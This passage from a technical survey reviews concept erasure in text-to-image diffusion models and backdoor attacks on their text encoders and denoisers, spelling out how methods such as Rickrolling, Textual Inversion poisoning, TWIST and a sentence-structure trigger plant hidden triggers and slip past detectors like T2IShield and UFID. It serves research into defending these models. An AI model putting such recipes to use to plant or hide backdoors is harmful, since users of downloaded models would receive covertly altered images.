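| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The model still works after 100 erasures but breaks down somewhere before 500. These scores come from ordinary captions, so the damage extends well beyond art. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability. The number of edits may be enough to explain the breakdown, since 500 edited vectors can affect most of the 768 dimensions that all other words also use.

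*SPEED* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between erasure error and preservation error, and treats UCE as a weighted sum of the two. If the protected vectors leave some directions free, an editor can make the preservation error exactly zero by confining the change to those directions. Researchers are still working on closed-form erasure, for example in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) deals with requests that arrive one after another, where each new edit changes matrices that earlier edits altered.

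### Erasure by training

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train the U-Net instead of calculating new weights. Their method, ESD, needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\epsilon_0$, acts as the teacher, and the model in training, $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

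This is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. After training, naming the concept pushes the picture away from it.

The ESD-x variant of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits the removal of artists' styles. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net and weakens the concept whether or not the prompt names it. Removing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also made images in other artists' styles lose some of their distinctiveness.

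ESD-x was tested on five modern artists and artistic topics. Thirteen people each saw five genuine works and one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the further image. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and genuine works averaged only 3.85. After erasure, the imitations averaged 1.12. Two methods that steer generation without changing the model's weights averaged 2.00 and 2.22.

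Given 4,703 prompts, many of which don't mention nudity, the original model produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. After ESD-u erased nudity from the model, the detector found them in 134. It found them in 417 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. A larger $\eta$ erases more nudity but does more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

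Researchers ran the same object test on UCE and ESD-u. They erased one of ten object classes at a time, generated 500 images per class, and counted how many a classifier recognised. Recognition should fall for the erased class and stay the same for the other nine.

| Erased class | Original | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine, original | Other nine, ESD-u | Other nine, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
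| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 77.4% | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Average of ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

UCE did better on both counts, even without a list of protected concepts. ESD-u often removed only the most typical details, such as the crosses on a church, and left the building in the image. But the test favors UCE because the prompts contain the class name whose outputs UCE edits. It doesn't show whether French horns would also disappear from pictures of an orchestra.

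The order was reversed in the nudity test, where many prompts don't name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues report a reduction of 49% for UCE and 64% for ESD-u, while the ESD paper reports 83% for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector. When two runs of one method differ this much, small gaps between methods are hard to interpret.

### Which layers to train, and towards what

The nudity results suggest that cross-attention is the wrong place to remove something that appears in images without being named in the prompt. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) supports this, reporting that training the other layers left significantly less nudity than training cross-attention alone.

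*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports a conflicting result. Training only the cross-attention layers with a different target gave much lower nudity rates than ESD-x, and the paper suggests that ESD's negative guidance is the real weakness. Both findings can be true, since training more layers may be better with an ESD-like target but unnecessary with another.

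*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) also uses a different target. Its method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to treat "Grumpy Cat" as the anchor concept, an ordinary "cat". The original model first generates 1,000 pictures from prompts about cats. The method then replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts and trains the model to predict the same noise for both wordings. This takes about five minutes per concept. Training with an ordinary loss on pictures of random cats labelled "Grumpy Cat" also works, but it is slower and does more harm to related concepts. This version resembles how an attacker poisons training data.

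They compared training the key and value matrices, the text encoder's starting vectors for words, and the whole U-Net. All three removed the concept. Changing only the word vectors did slightly less damage to related concepts than changing the key and value matrices, but a small spelling mistake was enough to bring the concept back. The tokeniser presumably splits a misspelled name into other tokens, whose starting vectors the training didn't change. The key and value matrices act on the encoder's output, where the two spellings probably have similar vectors, so changing these matrices should affect both.

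Erasing a name can fail even when it is spelled correctly, because other tokens also carry information about it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end marker, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method combines a closed-form edit with training, in three steps:

1. A closed-form edit changes how the U-Net reads the words around the name. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky". The output for "airplane" itself stays the same at this stage.
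2. A LoRA for each concept weakens the attention map of the name in the region where the object appears. This uses eight generated images per concept. The training concentrates on later denoising steps, when a vague face turns into a particular person, so that erasing Bill Clinton does less harm to other people called Bill or Clinton.
3. A second closed-form calculation combines the LoRAs into one set of matrices. Each concept's name should get the output that its own LoRA would give, while general concepts keep their original outputs. Simply averaging the LoRAs made them interfere with each other.

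Like UCE, MACE changes only the key and value matrices. Lu and colleagues used it to erase up to 100 concepts and report better results than earlier methods for objects, celebrities, explicit content and artists' styles. They add that concentrating on the later steps helps little when the erased names share no words.

### Erasure under joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x or UCE to change, and after the first block, their text vectors depend on the picture. Both are also rectified flow models, which learn to predict a velocity (the direction from noise towards the image) instead of the noise.

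*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this second reason, and reports that it suppressed concepts poorly there, especially when training was limited to cross-attention parameters. "Fundamentally" seems too strong, because ESD's loss can be rewritten in terms of velocities, as in EraseAnything, a 2025 method for FLUX.1. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), EraseAnything trains a LoRA by alternating between two levels. The lower level combines the rewritten ESD loss with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. The upper level preserves unrelated concepts, partly through ordinary training and partly by comparing attention features between concepts. *EraseAnything++* (2026) develops the approach further.

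Other methods for these models leave the weights unchanged. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a method called DVE computes the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and for a harmless one. During generation, it corrects the picture only if the velocity for the user's prompt points towards the unwanted concept. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) uses a single steering vector on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 and reports state-of-the-art erasure of celebrities, styles and nudity. These methods suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the model can usually leave the correction out.

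Several groups have compared older methods with new ones on these models, after adapting the older ones:

- *GEM* (2026) tests ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE alongside EraseAnything and another FLUX method. It leaves out two popular methods for older models, Receler and STEREO, because they did not function on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. The number of training steps for ESD had to vary with the concept, from 100 for a celebrity to 500 for nudity.
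- *Mosaic* (2026) adapts MACE by applying its last step, the calculation that combines LoRAs, to the linear layers of a diffusion transformer. For EraseAnything, it averages the LoRAs for the different concepts.
- *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) adapts ESD and Concept Ablation to FLUX.1 by training the same parts of the model as EraseAnything, and runs UCE with its default settings. Its own method, HiRM, edits only a CLIP text encoder. Putting that encoder into FLUX.1 cut nudity by almost half and left the CLIP score on 1,000 ordinary captions unchanged, which the paper calls competitive with the methods trained on FLUX. DiffQuickFix, which also edits CLIP, had little effect there.

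The HiRM result is surprising because FLUX.1 takes only the pooled embedding from CLIP, while the unedited T5 encoder still encodes the individual words. Nudity may be easier to remove this way because it affects the whole picture. Changing the pooled embedding alone is less likely to turn a French horn into something else. About half of the nudity remained, so editing only CLIP does not come close to complete erasure in this model.

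These adaptations also differ from the original methods, so a poor result for "ESD" or "MACE" on FLUX applies only to one group's version, with that group's choice of layers and training steps.

### Whether an erased concept is gone

The ESD paper claimed in 2023 that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later evidence contradicts this.

The worked example shows one reason. After the edit, the source $(1,0)$ no longer produces its old output, $(1,0)$, but the input $(11,-10)$ produces it exactly. That input is about 15 times as long as the source, and a text encoder might never produce anything like it. But a real model has many more dimensions and possible inputs, and the edit redirects only some of those inputs. The rest of the U-Net can still draw the concept if it receives suitable keys and values.

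*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that this happens in practice. Its method, RECE, starts with a closed-form edit, then calculates text vectors that make the edited model produce the erased concept again, and erases those too. The version tested in *Continual Concept Erasure* edits the value matrices and runs three such rounds. A regularisation term limits the damage to other concepts, and the whole calculation takes about three seconds. The RECE paper reports more thorough erasure than earlier methods and better resistance to tools that search for ways around the erasure, with little loss of quality.

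*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) finds the same problem in the newer FLUX models, which still produce unsafe content when attacked after erasure. It identifies attention maps as crucial, because erasure suppresses a concept's maps and an attack can reactivate them.

Most attempts at more robust erasure include an attack in the training. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a small added module, the eraser, against prompts that the program learns during training to bring the concept back. A second training term confines the eraser's effect to the concept to reduce damage elsewhere. The paper aims for erasure that also withstands paraphrases and reports better results than previous methods. Such training can only prepare a model for attacks similar to those it has seen, so a good result against known attacks is weaker evidence of robustness to new ones. The same caution applies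 to erasing a backdoor's target from a tampered model.

AdvUnlearn also trains against attacks, and its developers compared training different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), changing the text encoder gave the best robustness, better than changing the U-Net. This may be because every layer of the U-Net receives the prompt through the encoder. But the robustness holds only against attacks through the prompt, because anyone who has the model can restore the original encoder file, as with DiffQuickFix.

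## Backdoors in the text encoder

Researchers have planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion's text encoder by retraining the whole encoder, adding a word to its vocabulary, or editing a single matrix. These methods differ in what can serve as a trigger and in how much they degrade images generated from clean prompts. The usual metrics don't capture some of that degradation.

### Training a copy against the original

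Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) presented what they call the first backdoor attack on the text encoder of an image model in *Rickrolling the Artist*. In their example, a prompt about a boat on a lake produces a boat, but the same prompt with a Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin "o" produces the singer Rick Astley.

The method needs a collection of captions but no images:

1. The program loads two copies of the CLIP text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, becomes the backdoored encoder.
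2. It takes captions that contain an "o" and replaces every "o" with the Cyrillic letter. The student encodes these captions, and the teacher encodes the target prompt, such as "a photo of Rick Astley dancing". The backdoor loss is low when the two outputs are similar.
3. It gives other captions, unchanged, to both encoders. The utility loss is low when the student's output is similar to the teacher's.
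4. It adjusts the student's weights to lower both losses, then repeats the process with new captions.

If $E$ is the teacher, $\tilde E$ the student and $y$ the target prompt, the losses are

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(E(y),\,\tilde E(x\oplus\text{trigger})\big), \qquad L_{\text{utility}} = -\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x\in X'}\cos\big(E(x),\,\tilde E(x)\big)$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{utility}} + \beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The U-Net takes no part in this. It draws the target because a triggered prompt now gives it nearly the same vectors as the target prompt would. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

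Struppek and colleagues also trained encoders with only one of the two losses, which shows what each loss contributes. The first two columns of numbers are cosine similarities between encoder outputs. For the last column, they classified photographs using the altered text encoder with CLIP's original image encoder.

| Training | Triggered prompts, similarity to target | Clean prompts, similarity to original | FID | Classification accuracy |
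|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Both losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Utility loss only | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The utility loss keeps the embeddings of clean prompts close to the originals, and without it the encoder is useless for anything except the target. The small rise in FID seems to come from the retraining itself, since training with the utility loss alone, without a backdoor, raises FID just as much.

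Images from triggered prompts had an average CLIP score of 30.8 against the target prompt, compared with 30.3 for images the clean model generated from the target prompt itself. The backdoor therefore produces the target about as well as a direct request does. Struppek and colleagues did not report an attack success rate, but Li and colleagues later tested the same method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured a rate of about 90%.

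Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes of "o" worked as well as the Cyrillic one, and so did emojis. Scanning prompts for non-Latin letters would catch the look-alikes but not acronyms or ordinary words used as triggers. When one encoder held 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, the targets still appeared and classification accuracy fell only slightly. Struppek and colleagues put that encoder into an image search program without adapting it, and swapping one letter in the query changed which pictures the search returned.

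A second version of the attack adds an attribute to the picture instead of replacing the whole scene, so the change is harder to notice. During training, the program swaps one letter in each caption for the trigger, and the teacher encodes the same caption with the attribute in place of the word that contained the letter. The attacker can then make a picture black and white, for example, by appending a keyword that contains the trigger, and the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning. With ordinary words as triggers, this version linked "male" to additional attributes and turned some politicians into other people.

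The attack sometimes fails to remove all of the original prompt's content, particularly when the trigger is in a keyword at the end. This is probably due to CLIP's causal attention, since a late trigger can't change the vectors for earlier words such as "boat" and "lake". After a short prompt, however, the end marker and padding fill most of the 77 positions, which may be why an emoji at the very end was enough to produce the target. The attribute version could not always change celebrities' appearance much.

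Struppek and colleagues proposed using the same training to remove unwanted concepts. The unwanted word becomes the trigger, and the target is an empty string or a harmless replacement. They applied this to words for nudity and showed example pictures with the nudity removed. Prompts that imply nudity without naming it, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce it, a weakness shared by ESD-x and UCE.

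### Teaching the encoder a new word

A backdoor can also be a single added vector. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* plants backdoors with two methods that people normally use to teach a model about their own dog or backpack from a few photographs. Textual Inversion adds an entry to the tokeniser's vocabulary and learns an embedding vector for it, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1, while all the other weights stay fixed. DreamBooth trains the denoiser to draw the new object for existing tokens and leaves the text encoder unchanged. An attacker might prefer Textual Inversion because it only has to train one vector.

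In both cases the attacker supplies pictures that don't match the words. The researchers used four to six photographs of an object, and in one example they trained the model to generate a particular Chow Chow for "beautiful car". Textual Inversion adds the two-word phrase to the vocabulary as a single new entry, while "beautiful" and "car" keep their own entries and meanings. Only the exact phrase triggers the backdoor, so "a beautiful red car" would presumably still produce a car.

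A made-up word such as "[V]" also works as a trigger but is easier to notice. A model taught that "[V]" means a certain drinks can responded to "[V] car" with cars that had the can's texture, which might make a user suspicious. A trigger phrase that includes an ordinary noun did not affect other objects in this way.

They tested each method with two triggers and five target objects. For each combination, they generated 100 pictures and used CLIP to decide whether each looked more like the target or the object named in the trigger. They also prompted the ten backdoored models for ordinary objects, without a trigger.

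| | Clean model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ten combinations | – | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| Ordinary cars recognised | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Ordinary fridges recognised | 94% | 99% | 6% |
| Ordinary dogs recognised | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The researchers attribute DreamBooth's lower success to a conflict in training. The model has already learned what "car" looks like and must now also produce a dog for the same word, so it sometimes draws one and sometimes the other. Textual Inversion starts from a vector without an established meaning. It also can't affect prompts without the new entry, because it doesn't change any existing weights.

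The damage from DreamBooth is so severe that any user would notice it. Some of it could come from training the U-Net on so few images rather than from the mismatched pictures, since the paper has no control model trained for the same number of steps on matching pictures.

The claim that even one picture can be enough is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers varied how many of six training pictures showed the target dog, and the rest showed ordinary cars. Textual Inversion succeeded in 1% of cases when one or two pictures showed the dog, 75% when three did and 98% when five did. This test measures how much contradictory evidence the method tolerates. Testing the claim would require training on only one picture.

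A Textual Inversion backdoor seems easier to find than the researchers suggest. They consider it hard to find because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim does not know which one is new. But CLIP's original vocabulary is public, so a program can list the additions immediately, and an unfamiliar entry made of two everyday words would then stand out. The list would not show what picture an entry produces, but the user could generate a few images with each.

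### A backdoor as censorship

People also share the vectors that Textual Inversion produces, because they are tiny files that anyone can add to their own copy of a model. Someone who publishes a vector for the Eiffel Tower cannot stop others from misusing it, for example by generating pictures of the tower on fire to support a rumour. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* that the publisher put a backdoor into the vector to prevent this.

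The publisher chooses $N$ words to censor and an unrelated picture $x_i$ for each. Training then looks for the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(x,\,y(v)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(x_i,\,y(v)\oplus w_i\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the tower, $y(v)$ is a caption that contains the new word, $w_i$ is a censored word, and $\ell$ is the usual denoising loss. The first term links the new word to the tower, and each further term makes the new word produce the unrelated picture when it is combined with a censored word such as "on fire". Training changes only $v$, so its 768 numbers have to encode both the tower and all the backdoors. Wu and colleagues warn that these compete for the vector's limited capacity, which restricts how many words it can censor.

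Unlike concept erasure, this method does not require users to run an edited model, because the restriction is in the shared vector. But it protects only that vector, so anyone with a few photographs of the Eiffel Tower can train an unrestricted one, and Stable Diffusion can already draw the tower from its ordinary name. The method seems more useful for a private person's face or an unpublished character, because the publisher may have the only pictures.

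### Changing a single matrix

TWIST, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no training captions or images. It runs the trigger word through the encoder in several short phrases and records the input vectors to one feed-forward matrix. It then uses gradient descent to find a small change to that layer's output that brings the encoder's final output for "dog" close to a clean encoder's output for "cat". It writes this change into the matrix as a rank-one edit, using the kind of formula derived above for ReFACT. The matrix has about 2.36 million weights ($768 \times 3{,}072$). The procedure takes 25 seconds and about 4 GB of graphics memory.

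TWIST probably has different side effects from ReFACT, which protects other words using the matrix $C$, a set of statistics from ordinary text. The published TWIST algorithm has no such matrix and uses the trigger's own average key, scaled to length 1. Any word whose key overlaps with that of "dog" will therefore shift too, as in the two-dimensional example without $C$.

Li and colleagues compared TWIST with other attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each pair, they generated 500 images from 50 prompt templates and judged them with an image classifier. The clean model had an FID of 23.80.

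| Attack | Dog → cat | Car → cow | Elephant → zebra | Cake → pizza | Average | FID | Weights changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 87.4% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 24.83 | 123M | 53 s |
| Personalisation | 97.2% | 36.0% | 87.0% | 78.2% | 74.6% | 28.49 | 860M | 118 s |
| TWIST | 93.0% | 89.2% | 97.2% | 84.6% | 91.0% | 24.17 | 2.36M | 25 s |

Li and colleagues advertise a 78% improvement over the state of the art, by which they mean EvilEdit. The gain over Rickrolling is 0.65 percentage points, which is negligible with four pairs. TWIST's real advantages are that it is faster, needs no data and changes about one fiftieth as many weights. The row for personalisation also understates how well that approach can work. Its 860 million changed weights match the size of the U-Net, so Li and colleagues evidently tested the DreamBooth version and not the more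 successful Textual Inversion.

The success rates are somewhat uncertain. For dog to cat on the same Stable Diffusion 1.5, other tables in the paper list TWIST at 100% instead of 93%. The paper's comparison across image models, where TWIST stayed at 95% or above, also tests only that pair.

An encoder with five of these edits still produced the right target in 91.6% of cases. The trigger can also be a symbol such as "*", which the user or a prompt tool adds to the sentence. The letter "ô" worked as a trigger in 95.4% of cases. An everyday word is a riskier trigger for the attacker, since anyone who asks for a dog will see a cat and may discard the file.

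Li and colleagues tried the edit at layers 3 to 11. It worked best at layer 7, with an average success rate of 91% over four pairs, and much less well near either end of the range. They conclude that layer 7 is a bottleneck where CLIP aligns language with images. The earlier results with ReFACT make this doubtful, because ReFACT changes the same kind of matrix and succeeded almost every time at every layer its developers tried. If the information had to pass through layer 7, edits elsewhere should have failed for both methods. The sharp peak may have more to do with how TWIST searches for its change than with CLIP.

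Many users add a LoRA to a downloaded model, which could accidentally weaken a backdoor. Li and colleagues took ten LoRAs from Civitai and measured how often backdoors still worked after adding them. Five of the LoRAs were unrelated to the backdoors, such as one for a gym storeroom. With these five, TWIST succeeded in 77.6% to 94.6% of cases, with an average of 88%, and Rickrolling averaged 81%.

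The other five, which the paper calls target-specific, gave an average of 64% for TWIST and 50% for Rickrolling. These averages hide very different outcomes:

| LoRA | Rickrolling | TWIST |
|---|---|---|
| NovaDog | 81.0% | 97.4% |
| cute-dog_midjourney-style-dog | 79.4% | 93.2% |
| Dog_Side_Eye_v1.0 | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Dog-Bichon-Maltes | 4.2% | 41.0% |
| dogshake | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Judging by their names, all five LoRAs depict dogs. If the backdoor mapped "dog" to "cat", as in most of the paper's single-pair tests, they relate to the trigger, not the target. A LoRA that strongly biases the U-Net toward drawing dogs could plausibly override an encoder output that means "cat". But three of the five hardly weakened TWIST, so a user cannot count on this. A user who didn't know the trigger would also have no reason to choose a dog LoRA.

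### A sentence structure as the trigger

Detectors look for two traces that backdoors triggered by a fixed word or character tend to leave. The generated images stay nearly the same when the rest of the prompt changes, and the trigger's attention map imposes a similar pattern on the maps of the other tokens. *Trigger without Trace* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), previously titled *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, presents a text-encoder backdoor that leaves much weaker traces.

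Its trigger is a grammatical structure. Any sentence with the same sequence of determiners, nouns, prepositions and verb as "His dog in the yard barked at the man" activates the backdoor, whatever its topic. With one of the targets, these sentences produce an image of the Eiffel Tower at midnight. The researchers looked for structures that rarely occur in a large collection of real users' prompts, most of which are little more than strings of nouns. A language model then wrote 1,100 sentences with the chosen structure.

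The training resembles Rickrolling's, with a frozen teacher and a trainable student, but Zhang and colleagues made the clean examples by swapping, adding or deleting words in the triggered sentences. Since a triggered sentence and its clean counterpart share most of their words, the student can only tell them apart by structure. This also weakens the first trace, because a small change to a triggered prompt switches the backdoor off.

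A third loss penalises differences between triggered and clean prompts in how the attention maps of different tokens vary together. The U-Net runs during training to produce these maps, but only the text encoder's weights change.

The researchers tested four targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three detectors. Two are versions of T2IShield, which examines attention maps, and the third, UFID, checks how much the images change when the prompt changes. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged, and any flag on the clean model is a false positive.

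| Model | Attack success rate | T2IShield, first version | T2IShield, second version | UFID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 9.6% | 6.3% | 15.4% | 19.08 |
| Rickrolling | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% | 72.05 |
| Sentence structure | 97.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 20.82 |

The detectors flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. The attention penalty accounts for much of this, because without it the first version of T2IShield caught nearly all triggered prompts. The backdoor also survived moderate retraining, still working in 85.5% of cases after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on ordinary captions for 500 steps.

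The comparison with Rickrolling needs some caution. An FID of 72 indicates a badly damaged model, while Struppek and colleagues measured an FID increase of about 0.5 for their own attack, and Li and colleagues measured an increase of about 1. Zhang and colleagues probably trained a much rougher version of Rickrolling. A more careful version might also have been harder to detect.

The paper's own 97.5% comes from 100 test sentences written by the same language model that wrote the training sentences. It is unknown how often people's own sentences with this structure would trigger the backdoor. The structure's rarity prevents accidental discovery, but it also means that few victims would trigger the backdoor themselves, so an attacker would have to supply the prompt or control a tool that rewrites it. Longer structures raised FID more, possibly because the student then linked unrelated words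 to the target.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

All of these studies check that clean prompts still work, usually on a broad sample of captions. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested clean prompts that are close in meaning to the target. They used the attribute version of Rickrolling with the character "6" as trigger and black-and-white photography as target. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", without a "6", the backdoored model drew it in colour, which showed that the attack had damaged the model's ability to produce the style the trigger was supposed to add.

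To measure this, they define the Semantic Drift Score of a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the clean and the backdoored encoder. The score is 0 if the backdoor has not changed the direction of the prompt's embedding. For the black-and-white backdoor, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo" to get 120 prompts near the target. Their 120 control prompts had the same subjects with neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". None contained the trigger.

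| Target of the backdoor | Mean drift near the target, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

These ratios don't measure the absolute size of the drift. If the controls hardly move, even a modest drift near the target gives a large ratio. Each ratio also describes a single target, which is little evidence that styles are generally more fragile than objects.

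Chen and Zhu explain the pattern with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. Let $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the drift of a prompt, $x_0$ the target and $x_0 + \delta$ a prompt with a similar meaning. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the drift at $x_0$. The utility loss keeps clean prompts in place, including the target itself, so the first term is small. But the backdoor loss forces triggered prompts of all kinds to end up at that same place. According to Chen and Zhu, this distorts the space around the target, and the distortion appears in $J$.

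A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose $\Delta f(x_0) = 0$ and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

A prompt that differs from the target by $(0.4, 0)$ drifts by 0.2, while one that differs by $(0, 0.4)$ drifts by only 0.008. The backdoor may therefore ruin one prompt and leave another almost unchanged, even when both are equally close to the target in meaning.

Their measurements fit this description. Small changes of wording altered the drift more around black-and-white prompts than around controls, and the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. However, the argument describes the damage better than it explains its cause, because the equation does not require $J$ to be large near the target. A simpler cause may also contribute. General captions seldom mention black-and-white photography, so the utility loss does little to limit drift around those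 prompts. If so, an attacker could reduce the drift by adding captions that mention it to the training data, which would make drift a less reliable sign of a backdoor.

Chen and Zhu generated images with both encoders from the same random seeds and compared their CLIP scores. For the black-and-white style backdoor, scores fell significantly more for affected prompts than for controls ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$), and the worst fell by about 10 points, a third of the usual score. For the dog object backdoor, they found no significant difference ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$). They still describe severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures offer little support for this. At the 5% mark, the loss was 2.6 points for dog prompts and 2.3 for controls, and at the 1% mark, the controls did marginally worse.

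An average over general captions can easily miss damage of this kind. Suppose one caption in 200 asks for a black-and-white picture, each of these loses 10 points, and the rest do not change. The average then falls by $10/200$, or 0.05 points, which most papers would report as no change. The 0.98 similarity for clean prompts in the Rickrolling study is this kind of average. The clean-prompt scores for TWIST also come from general captions, so they would not show whether turning dogs into cats has changed images of wolves or puppies.

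The damage depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. When Chen and Zhu used Textual Inversion for the black-and-white target, the score changes for related prompts and controls were mostly close to zero and largely overlapped. One would expect this because Textual Inversion leaves all existing weights unchanged. A few prompts did lose points, but this may just be noise in the generated images or their scores.

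Chen and Zhu argue that disabling the trigger will not repair the drift if the encoder's weights have changed. A typical repair edits the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty prompt. For prompts without the trigger, the repaired encoder's output remains about the same as the backdoored one's, so the black-and-white cat would still come out in colour. They base this on reasoning and did not test repaired models. They propose training the encoder to match a clean reference on many different prompts while keeping similar prompts close together. Anyone with a clean reference of the same encoder could use it directly, so this remedy would mainly help people who want to keep other changes in the altered file.

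## Backdoors in cross-attention and the rest of the denoiser

Restoring the original text encoder doesn't remove a backdoor in the denoiser, which is the largest part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and often the reason someone downloads an altered copy. Early attacks on the denoiser trained all of it for hours. Later ones change the key and value matrices in about a second, or train a small part of the network.

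### Training on poisoned pairs

BadT2I, an attack that Zhai, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, poisons pairs of captions and pictures. The attacker adds a trigger to a caption, pairs it with a picture that shows the target, and fine-tunes the U-Net on these pairs together with ordinary ones. The target can be a patch of pixels, an object or a style. In its simplest form, training of this kind minimises

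$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c')\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c'$ is the text embedding of a triggered caption, $z'_t$ is the noisy latent of a target picture, and $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy of the clean denoiser. The first term links the trigger to the target, and the second keeps the predictions for clean prompts unchanged. Rickrolling uses two losses for the same purposes, but compares text embeddings instead of predicted noise.

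BadT2I is slow because every training step runs the U-Net. Wang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for EvilEdit, needed 43,962 seconds (just over 12 hours) to plant one backdoor with BadT2I. Rickrolling took 64 seconds on the same hardware.

VillanDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) is a single framework for backdoors triggered by words in the prompt or by patterns hidden in the initial noise. For prompt triggers, it can train only the denoiser and leave the text encoder unchanged. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists it as changing both, but reports 1,066 million changed weights, which is more than the roughly 982 million in the U-Net and text encoder combined.

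In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who developed the semantic backdoor SemBD, VillanDiffusion succeeded on 90.8% of triggered images. Its FID was 24.48, almost identical to the clean model's 24.49, but its LPIPS on clean prompts was 0.67, against 0.19 for EvilEdit. The backdoored model therefore produced very different images from the original model, but evidently still good ones on average, and FID only measures that average quality.

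BAGM, by Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), compares attacks at different depths of the pipeline. *Awakening the Hydra*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes two of them, a shallow attack that alters the text encoder and a deep attack that fine-tunes the image generator to bind the trigger more firmly to the target. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) cites BAGM for a commercial use of such attacks, in which someone could tie a brand's logo to a trigger word and users might never notice the advertising in their pictures.

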